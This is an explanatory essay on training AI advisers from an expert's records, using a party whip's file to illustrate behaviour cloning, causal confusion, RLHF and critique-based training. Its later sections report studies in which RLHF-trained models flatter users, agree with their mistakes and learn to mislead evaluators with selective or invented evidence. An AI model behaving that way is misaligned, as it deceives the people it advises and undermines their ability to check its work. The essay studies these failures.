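Counting votes comes closest to meeting both conditions. Members who have rebelled before, or who have stopped returning calls, may well be more likely to rebel, and the vote soon shows whether the whip read them correctly. A chief whip can practise this hundreds of times, while a prime minister may decide on war only once or twice in a career. That is too little practice to learn the cues that matter in war, even if those cues are valid, as Kahneman and Klein suppose.

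However, the invented whip's feedback is incomplete, because nobody learns how a postponed vote would have gone. A whip could grow more cautious over the years without seeing any sign of having become too cautious, and a model trained on the file would learn the same caution.

The whip could get better feedback by recording forecasts and having them scored, as in the tournaments. Before each vote, the whip would write down the chance that each doubtful member will rebel, and a clerk would calculate the Brier scores afterwards. If 340 of the 400 votes in the file went ahead, with four doubtful members each, this would have produced 1,360 scored forecasts, compared with the 121 questions answered by the average tournament forecaster. The scores wouldn't cover the postponed votes, which were probably the hardest to predict, but they would show whether the whip predicts members' votes better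 than a colleague does, or better than assuming that everyone will vote as they did last time.

### How a copy can beat the expert

Premise 1 also needs a qualification, because a copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Psychologists found this with very simple copies long before language models existed.

Suppose the whip rates every member's risk of rebelling from 0 to 10. A statistician then finds the linear formula that best reproduces those ratings from facts in the file, such as the number of past rebellions and recent complaints. The formula multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is fitted only to the whip's ratings, not to how members then voted. The whip might rate the same member 7 on Monday morning and 4 late on Thursday, but the formula always gives the same rating for the same facts. It keeps the whip's usual way of weighing the evidence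 and removes the effect of tiredness and mood.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg built a linear model of each psychologist from their ratings alone, then compared the psychologist's ratings and the model's with the patients' actual diagnoses.

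Goldberg measured accuracy as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The difference is small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When he built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the remaining patients, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

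Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked even better, with a correlation of 0.35, because one person's lapses tend to cancel out another's. A party with several experienced whips might therefore gain more by averaging their independent ratings than by modelling one of them.

The lens model equation explains how a copy can win:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

It compares two linear formulas that use the same cues. One predicts what actually happens and the other predicts what the judge will say.

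- **r** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes. The "e" stands for environment.
- **Rs** is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own judgments. The "s" stands for subject, and a low value often means that the judge is inconsistent.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
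- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is above 0 when the judge departs from their own formula in the same direction as reality departs from its formula.

Suppose G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0. The second half of the equation is then zero, and the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. A linear model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × Re = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The model has no information that the judge lacks, but it is more accurate because it applies the judge's weights the same way every time.

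Later reviews also found that models of judges were, on average, more accurate than the judges themselves. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 experimental settings and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that the model did better than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, which came from medicine, business, education and other fields but not politics. The average gain over novices was 0.12. Over experts it was only 0.03, which could be due to chance, so an experienced whip might gain little from such a model.

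A model can beat a judge without having learned the judge's skill. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges. So the judge's particular weights may contribute little, and much of the benefit may come from choosing sensible cues and adding them up consistently.

### When the expert beats the copy

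When C is above 0, the judge's departures from the formula carry real information, and the model's advantage shrinks. With the numbers above, the judge is more accurate than the model once C passes 0.225. At C = 0.3, for example, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14 to the judge's accuracy, raising it to about 0.58, while the model's stays at 0.54.

Member B's silence is a case of this kind. A linear formula gives silence the same weight for every member, so if silence is usually a good sign, the formula will treat B as safe. The whip knows that B is not safe. The whip's high rating for B is the most valuable rating in the file, although it looks like an inconsistency to the statistician.

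The whip may also have noticed something the clerk never recorded. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them, and models of the judges had a smaller advantage. Whips find most of their own cues, so a model built from the clerk's file could miss much of what makes the whip worth consulting.

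Some of this lost information can be recovered. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reanalyzed Goldberg's data to find what the psychologists knew that the linear formulas left out. Earlier research had tested 65 complex rules that clinicians commonly used with the personality test, and only one had added anything, which could easily have been chance. Ganzach instead used patterns he found in the psychologists' ratings. The psychologists considered both a patient's average score on related scales and how uneven those scores were. This made sense because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, even without the others.

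Adding these patterns to the best linear formula raised its accuracy on new patients from 0.44 to 0.46 in one test and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. The gains are small, but the patterns came from the psychologists' judgments, after the rules clinicians commonly used had failed to help. A more flexible model could likewise learn from the whip's ratings that silence means different things from different members, provided the file records who usually complains.

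Goldberg proposed modelling judges for situations where nobody has reliable records of the outcomes. Decisions about pension reform and war are examples, but without outcomes nobody can measure G, which shows whether the expert weighs the evidence correctly. If G is zero, the model's accuracy is zero, however consistent it is. Modelling removes an expert's random errors but keeps any mistaken theory the expert applies to every case, so a model of an adviser who believes bombing always brings an enemy to the negotiating table would recommend bombing more consistently than the adviser did.

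## Learning from demonstrations

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to train an AI model on an expert's record. Developers train the model to predict what the expert did in each situation. Goldberg's linear formulas predicted psychologists' ratings in much the same way, but they used a few numbers, while a language model can use the clerk's whole note. The evidence on how well this works comes from driving, games, robotics, chemistry and chatbots, not from politics.

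### Copying 400 decisions

Each of the whip's 400 records becomes a training example. The input is the clerk's note, and the output is the whip's decision to go ahead or postpone. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model reads a record without the decision and gives a probability to each option.
2. The training program looks up what the whip did and calculates a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to that decision.
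3. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to another record.

If the whip postponed a vote, the penalty is 0.11 for a model that had given postponement a 90% chance, 0.69 for one that had given it 50%, and 2.30 for one that had given it 10%, so confident mistakes are penalized most heavily. The whip went ahead in 340 of the 400 cases, and a model that gave every vote an 85% chance of going ahead would average a penalty of 0.42. A model has learned something about the whip's judgment only if it averages below 0.42 on records that developers kept out of training.

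Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that language models learn to write by minimizing the same penalty, the log loss. Pretraining is in effect behavior cloning of everyone who wrote the training text.

The penalty does not depend on whether the bill passed. If the whip was wrong to postpone a vote, the model still gets the lowest penalty for predicting the postponement with certainty.

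### One mistake leads to another

Managing a difficult bill takes weeks, and each decision changes the situation for the next one. Suppose a model runs the pensions campaign for 30 days, making one decision a day. On day three it threatens Member B, which the whip would never do. B tells some friends, and by day five the model faces an organized revolt. The file contains nothing like this because the whip never provoked a revolt, so the model is more likely to make another mistake.

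*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse a cloned model can do than the expert it copies. Let T be the number of decisions, and ε the average chance that the model departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert's decisions lead to. If the worst possible day counts as a loss of 1, the model's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With one decision a day for 30 days and ε = 0.02, the limit is 30² × 0.02 = 18, equivalent to 18 of the worst possible days.

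This is the worst case, and it requires the bad luck of having the risk concentrated at the start. An average error rate of 2% over 30 days could mean a 60% chance of a mistake on the first day and none on the other 29. If a first-day mistake ruins the whole month, the expected loss is 0.6 × 30 = 18 days. If the risk is 2% every day, and the first mistake ruins that day and every day after it, the expected loss is just under 8 days.

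Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers train a model on the expert's records and let it act. They ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the model got into, add the answers to the training data, and retrain the model on all of it. They repeat this many times, so the data gradually comes to include the kinds of trouble the model causes and how the expert would handle them.

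The extra cost is then at most about uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most that a single departure can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a mistake spoils only one day, u is 1 and the limit is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 bad days, assuming the model's error rate is still 2% in the situations its own actions create. If a mistake can ruin the whole month whatever anyone does next, u is 30 and the limit is 18 again. DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that the expert could repair. A whip can usually repair a clumsy phone call, but perhaps not a threat that has reached the newspapers.

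Ross and colleagues tested this on video games. In a racing game, a program learned to steer a kart round a track floating in space from recordings of a person playing. Recording more laps did not reduce how often the program fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from the program's mistakes. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, also a program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it never demonstrated how to get unstuck.

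A good whip's file also contains few examples of getting out of trouble, because the whip notices it early. Another 400 well-managed votes would add little. Nobody would let a half-trained model manage a real party to get the missing examples, but it could run imaginary campaigns with former legislators playing the members. The whip could then write down what he or she would have done each day. This would take a lot of the whip's time, and how realistic the lessons were would depend on how well the former legislators played their parts.

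A clone's shortfall relative to the expert does not always grow with T². Foster and colleagues proved that it grows only in proportion to T if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the model is trained with the log loss, can represent how the expert decides, and uses the same weights at every step. Under these conditions, asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. In their experiments with an Atari game and a simulated walking robot, the clones did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer.

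Language models use the same weights at every step, but whips are less consistent. A whip might rate the same member 7 on Monday and 4 on Thursday though nothing has changed, and with inconsistent experts the T² penalty can return in the worst case. The simplest protection is to give the model fewer decisions. If it advises on one vote and the whip handles everything else, T is 1 and errors cannot compound.

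### Mistaking the brake light for the reason to brake

A cloned model can also predict the expert's decisions from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical model trained to drive from a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving almost perfectly, but on the road the model fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off.

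The whip's file could easily include effects of a decision that the model mistakes for reasons behind it. Suppose the clerk writes up each case in the evening, and the notes on postponed votes mention a call to the prime minister's office to rearrange the diary. The model learns to associate these calls with postponement. On the morning of the pensions vote, nobody has called because the decision hasn't been made yet, so the model recommends going ahead.

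Testing on records kept out of training would not reveal this mistake, because those records mention the diary calls too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game where one model received the current view and the car's recent path, and another received only the current view.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
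| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse, though the collision figures varied widely. A developer who had only the recordings would have picked the wrong model.

Models are especially likely to rely on past decisions as a cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies models that learn to repeat the expert's previous action, because in most recordings little changes from one moment to the next. If the whip's file showed what the whip decided about the same bill last week, a model could be right in most weeks by repeating that decision. It would be wrong in the weeks when the whip changed the decision, which is when the prime minister most needs advice.

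*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and says that each form of it has needed its own fix, unless developers could keep asking the expert, as in DAgger. More data may not help. In the robot controller the paper analyses, copying part of the input reproduces the expert's action exactly, so the shortcut would still work however much data was collected.

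The whip could expose the diary shortcut by answering questions about a few invented cases. de Haan and colleagues trained a model that could work from any subset of the cues, looked for situations where different subsets led to different actions, and asked the expert about those. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. Here, the developers would write a case in which somebody has called about the diary but no member is doubtful. The whip would say to go ahead, and that one answer would count heavily against the diary theory.

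Another option is to record what the expert paid attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer a cloned model towards the parts of the scene that matter to them. A whip's office could log which members' files the whip opened before deciding, and in what order. This may be more reliable than asking for reasons afterwards, since Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers confidently gave wrong ones. But a record that the whip opened B's file doesn't show how the whip interpreted it.

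### What the clerk leaves out

Some of the whip's best decisions look arbitrary in the file. Suppose 20 of the records are nearly identical, and the whip went ahead in 17 of them. In the other three, a friend of one of the doubtful members privately warned the whip that the member was going to rebel, and nobody told the clerk. The best prediction from the file is a 15% chance of postponement in each case. A model that recommends the more likely option will recommend going ahead every time, and will be wrong in the three cases where the whip had been warned.

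No way of reading the file reproduces the whip's decisions, so in the terms of imitation learning theory, the model cannot represent the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error. This error may also grow over a long campaign. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a model cannot represent the expert, its errors can increase with the length of the task even if it trains on the log loss, and that no variant of next-word training fully avoids this.

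Besides private warnings, the file omits the options the whip considered and rejected. The clerk records that the whip postponed the vote, but not that the whip first thought of offering B an amendment and dropped the idea because it would have annoyed six other members. A model trained on the file has no way to learn that the amendment was a bad idea, and may propose it.

Decisions not to act are even harder to find. Every morning for a week, the whip decides not to ring B because a call would look like panic. This may be the best judgment of the campaign, but it leaves no record. A file of only interventions would teach a model to intervene whenever someone describes a problem.

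Chemists have a similar difficulty with old records. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the products of chemical reactions, using a database of about 50,000 reactions from American patents. The database often omits the chemical that makes the reaction happen. Given these incomplete records, Kimi K3, a strong general model, typically predicted no reaction. A small model trained on the database did much better on those reactions. But the researchers acknowledge that trained models partly learn how the database records reactions, just as a model could identify the whip's postponements from the length of the clerk's notes.

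### Sounding like the whip

People who test a cloned model by reading its answers may overrate it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies were no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often false, and the crowd workers did not notice.

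Those models are now old, and the study did not show that imitation can transfer only style. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples of one task, answering factual questions of the kind Wikipedia covers, the model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that task. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding examples.

Later work has mostly trained models on a stronger model's written reasoning as well as its answers, which has improved their performance. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six copies made this way with similar models that had not had this training. The copies averaged 90.0% accuracy on reasoning problems, compared with 85.7% for the others, but were worse at deciding which problems needed more reasoning. The stronger model reasoned at greater length on the problems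 that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the copies and 0.53 for the models without the training. Hu and colleagues call this superficial mimicry, which seems too harsh for training that raised accuracy. Misjudging how much thought a problem needs would still be a real weakness in an adviser, who has to know which votes to consider most carefully.

Aneesh and colleagues found a more worrying gap in how a trained model responds to criticism. They trained a small model on Kimi K3's explanations of 40,000 reactions, which raised its accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%, and further practice on its own correct answers raised it to 42.8%. But when they told the model its answer was wrong, regardless of whether it was, it abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. When they neutrally asked it to review its answer, it abandoned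 only 3–6% of the correct ones. A prime minister who dislikes the advice to postpone will push back, and an adviser who changes sides in response can do more harm than good.

The explanations may be partly to blame. Kimi K3 had the right answer available when it wrote them, and only 11% contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". The small model used such phrases in every answer before training and in 13% afterwards. By contrast, in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning about mathematics problems often tried things out, went back over earlier steps and expressed uncertainty. Models trained on demonstrations seem to pick up whatever habits the demonstrations contain. Memos that the whip writes after the decision, with all the doubts left out, would be poor material for teaching a model how to doubt.

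### Doing better than the people it copied

A model trained to imitate people can also outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to play chess by predicting the next move in games from a public website. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another only from players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

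They did this by cancelling out the players' mistakes. Weak players make reasonable moves most of the time and blunder in different ways, so across many games the good move is often the most common one. The researchers used a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model chooses something other than its most likely option. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. At the normal temperature, it also imitates the players' blunders, and the gain disappears.

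Suppose five whips each predict about 70% of close votes correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of the five will be right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they learned the job from the same chief whip, the majority will be right only about 70% of the time.

The chess results show that this depends heavily on variety. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, so there is less random error to remove. They also stress that averaging gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of the people it learned from, and a majority vote would not have invented a new way to win B back.

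*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. It can combine the skills of specialists, if each specialist mostly acts within their own speciality. One whip may understand the newly elected members and another the former ministers, and a model trained on both whips could handle a rebellion that involved both groups. A model can also combine pieces of knowledge that no single person has combined, if the examples are varied enough to show how such pieces fit together.

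Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion chess games, while the whip has 400 records. Pretraining can make up for some of this shortage of data. When Aneesh and colleagues trained a stronger pretrained model on the same 40,000 explanations, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%. Kimi K3, which wrote the explanations, scored 57.4% without seeing the answers, although it had not trained on this database and the stronger model had. The small model reached only 31.0% with the same explanations, so much of what a model gains from demonstrations depends on what it has already learned.

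### Which decisions a file could teach

A file of demonstrations could work best for teaching a model to spot which votes need another count. Whips make this decision often, most of the relevant facts are on paper, and several whips' files could provide enough variety to cancel out individual lapses. Each case is a single decision, so errors have little chance to compound. A file is much less suited to teaching a model to run a month-long campaign or negotiate a coalition, where early mistakes affect all the later decisions and much of the work is done in private. For decisions about war, there would be hardly any demonstrations, and no two would be alike.

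Even for counting votes, the clerk would need to keep a different kind of record, written before the decision. An entry for the pensions vote might read:

> As of 6 p.m. on Wednesday, four are doubtful. B is silent, though B complained about the last five bills. There has been a private warning that B has decided. I considered an amendment for B but rejected it because six others would object. I also decided not to ring B. I put the chance of B rebelling at 70%. I recommend postponing, but I would go ahead if B complained.

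The last line is valuable because it describes a case that didn't happen and shows which fact the decision depended on. The clerk should also later add how B voted, and should take particular care over the campaigns that went wrong.

Experiments with simulated machines suggest that this kind of commentary helps. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attached short descriptions to recordings of tasks such as parking a car. The descriptions covered progress on the task, whether the action was good and how to correct it. Models trained with them did better than models trained by other methods, including several that rated the quality of each recording with a number. However, a program wrote the descriptions, and it is much easier to judge whether a car is badly parked than whether a vote is badly timed.

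In *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, Zhu (2026) asked people for general advice as well as demonstrations. For a racing game, the advice might be to slow down before a corner. A language model turned the advice into the structure of a driving program, and the demonstrations supplied the numbers, such as how much to slow down. The program learned from very few demonstrations, partly because the advice indicated which facts to ignore. A whip could explain that a member's silence matters only in comparison with how that member usually behaves, and a program could then estimate from the 400 records how much it matters.

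The private warning about B is the hardest part of the new entry to obtain. B's friend gave it to the whip in confidence, and may not give another if a clerk will write it down.

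## Learning from critique and comparison

A model can learn what the whip did from a file of past decisions, but to learn what is wrong with its own advice, it needs somebody to respond to that advice. Most of the evidence on how well models learn from such responses comes from customer service, online shopping, reading tests and programming. One large experiment comes from politics, but it measured persuasion rather than the quality of advice.

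### Three responses to one memo

Suppose the model writes a memo advising the prime minister to go ahead with Thursday's vote. The whip could choose a second draft that recommends postponing (a preference comparison), cross out the recommendation and write "postpone" (a corrected answer), or write the margin note about B's silence (a critique).

Only the critique mentions B. The correction gives the model the right recommendation for this bill but doesn't show whether the problem was B, the age of the count or something else. The comparison shows even less, because the two drafts probably also differ in length and tone, and the whip may have preferred the second for those reasons. Yang and colleagues make a similar objection to training on numerical scores, which can rank two attempts at parking a car without showing how to correct either.

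One comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Four hundred comparisons carry at most 400 bits, which is typically enough to store a 50-character sentence on a computer.

Comparison lets the whip, like Polanyi's witness, teach something they can recognize but cannot describe. Developers can help by changing one fact at a time. Suppose two cases differ only in whether B has complained. If the whip prefers "postpone" when B is silent and "go ahead" when B has complained, developers can learn much of what was in the margin note from those two choices.

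### How RLHF turns choices into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. A person picks the better of two memos on each of many questions.
2. The reward model learns to give every memo a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. Training makes high-scoring memos more likely, while a penalty stops the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In the second step, the scores predict choices through this formula, in which A and B are two memos:

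P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking A. If A scores 1 point more, the chance is 73%, and if A scores 3 points more, it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these chances. When the person picks the memo that the reward model rated lower, the training program raises that memo's score and lowers the other's.

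*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the third step in the ideal case. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for that answer and β measures how strongly training favors higher scores, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model recommends going ahead 60% of the time and postponing 40% of the time, and the reward model scores postponing 1 point higher. With β = 1, postponing rises to 64%. With β = 2, it rises to 83%. A mild preference among the judges can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the judges disagree about ends, the scores blend their preferences.

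### Training on an explanation of the mistake

In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested in October whether models learn more from critiques than from corrections. They used customer service and shopping tasks. In customer service, a model talks to a simulated airline or shop customer, looks up and changes bookings or orders, and has to follow a written company policy. In shopping, it searches a simulated online store and has to buy an item that meets every requirement in a request.

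Four student models each attempted every training task 16 times, and a critic, the language model Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step. Where a step was wrong, the critic explained the mistake and wrote the step the student should have taken. The researchers left the mistake in the record, added a message asking for an explanation and a better step, and trained the student to produce the critic's explanation followed by its correction. As in DAgger, the guidance covered situations that the student's own actions had led to. After training, the student worked without a critic.

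Four students and two kinds of task make eight settings. These are the average results on tasks that the students had not trained on:

| What the student learned from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 42.8% |
| Corrected steps, with the mistakes removed | 51.2% |
| Corrected steps, with the mistakes left in | 52.5% |
| Critiques without corrected steps | 57.4% |
| Critiques and corrected steps | 59.5% |

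Students trained on both critiques and corrected steps beat those trained on corrected steps alone in all eight settings, by 8.4 percentage points on average. One small model's 27-point gain on shopping raised that average, which was 5.6 over the other seven settings. Students trained only on critiques explaining their mistakes also beat those trained only on corrected steps in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, even though they never trained on what they should have done instead.

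Zeng and colleagues also trained the three smaller student models to copy the critic model's own complete runs, which is ordinary behavior cloning. This lowered the students' completion rates on shopping tasks from 24–43% to 15–19%, although the critic itself completed 53%. The students kept searching for more items until they ran out of turns. They had learned to search, but not to judge when to stop and buy. A model that copied a cautious party whip might similarly recommend another head count before every vote.

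On customer service, copying did better than critique for two of the three students:

| Student | Copied runs | Critiques and corrections | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50.4% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 53.8% | 52.1% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 53.3% | 60.3% | 56.0% |

The mixture worked best for both Gemma students, so a whip's office that already has a file of decisions should keep it. But copying may carry over less well to new cases. When the researchers gave the Nemotron student further practice with automatic scoring, the version that had copied whole runs did well on its training tasks but did no better on new ones than a version that had started with neither kind of lesson. The version trained on critiques finished about 5 points ahead of both. This test covered only one model, on customer service tasks.

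A second round of attempts and critiques raised every student's score on shopping, by 5.3 points on average. On customer service, it raised two students' scores and lowered two others', so more critique doesn't always help.

The critic in all of this work was a model, which had no tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense to pass on. Everything it contributed was already in words. A whip's critique could convey more, as the note about B did. But the whip could also give the wrong reason for a sound recommendation, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did for their choices, and the model would then learn the false explanation along with the recommendation.

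### When the critic knows the answer

The critic also had privileged information that the student lacked. In customer service, this included the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the critic and repeated the experiment with the three smaller students, success fell by 7.5 points on average. It fell by only 2.7 points when they left the critic the answers but withheld detailed advice on how to spot mistakes.

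Two of the three students did worse with explanations from a critic that lacked the privileged information than with corrections alone from a critic that had it.

The critic of a political memo seldom has the right answer. On Wednesday evening, the whip doesn't know how Thursday's vote would go, and may never find out. The whip may know things the model doesn't, such as the private warning from B's friend. But if the critique only says that B has decided to rebel, the model may learn to make confident claims about members without evidence. "Ask whether anyone close to B has spoken to us" is a better critique, because the model could have acted on it.

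Waiting for the result brings a different problem, hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the memo gave the bill an 80% chance of passing, the government went ahead, and it lost by two votes. On Friday, the whip may write that B's silence made the defeat obvious. But the forecast may have been reasonable, and other members may have been just as silent before votes the government won. After enough comments like this, the model would treat every silence as a warning.

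The whip could avoid much of this by writing the critique before the vote and keeping it. After many votes, a clerk could check which kinds of criticism had usually been right.

Developers can also judge a critique by its effect on the next draft. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a model revise its answer five times in response to each critique, and rewarded the critic according to how often another model preferred the revision to the original. This training raised one small critic's score from 70.8 to 81.1 out of 100, while training the same critic on which critiques looked better raised it only to 72.3. A whip's office could run the same check by having former whips compare unlabelled redrafts with the original memo.

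But a critic can learn to improve answers without learning to recognize which ones need improving. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this with mathematics problems in *Critique-RL*. Depending on how they rewarded the revised answer, their critics suggested too few changes to fix wrong answers or so many that they spoiled right ones. The critics did better when they were first trained to judge whether the original answer was correct, but this training needed problems with known answers.

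### Judges who like to hear that they are right

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can teach a model to flatter them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. To measure it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from a user who had the wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies higher scores on average. As the researchers generated more replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

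*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers leaves out most of what the judge knows, while agreement with the user remains an easy pattern for a model to learn. This seems too strong, since the reward models scored the correction higher on most of the questions.

Rewarding agreement is most dangerous when the model is uncertain. Suppose agreeing earns 1 extra point of reward and β = 1. A model that agreed with a mistaken prime minister 50% of the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 3% of the time. Political advice is unusually exposed because models are much less certain about what Member B will do than about the boiling point of water.

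Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that flattery gets worse when the person who asks the question also judges the answers. A prime minister who rated an adviser's memos would be in that position. It would be safer for the whip to rate the memos, provided the whip hadn't already announced a view.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

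Before the launch, automatic tests looked good and a trial group of users liked the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users approved of it, began withdrawing it three days later, and described the launch as "the wrong call". Like the whip, the testers had noticed that something was wrong before they could say what it was, and nobody had measured the problem.

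Users are unlikely to correct an AI's flattery themselves, because they enjoy it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford that compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. The people endorsed what the advice-seeker had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, talking to a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again. A prime minister who tried two AI advisers for a month might well choose the more flattering one, even if its advice was worse.

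### Convincing without being right

Judges can also reward an answer because it looks correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models, now old, on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to check it.

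RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On the reading task with the more specialized reward model, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

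Without being told to deceive anyone, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because their evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests. A whip who has three minutes between meetings to compare two memos would be easy to fool, and the model would learn from whatever the whip failed to catch.

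The experiment from politics rewarded persuasion instead of approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to models meant to change their minds on political issues. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

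With open models, using a reward model to pick the replies predicted to be most persuasive moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, but it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the models to copy successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion by only 0.26 points, a gain in persuasion that could be due to chance. With commercial models that had already had extensive training, the reward model added only 0.63 points of persuasion on average.

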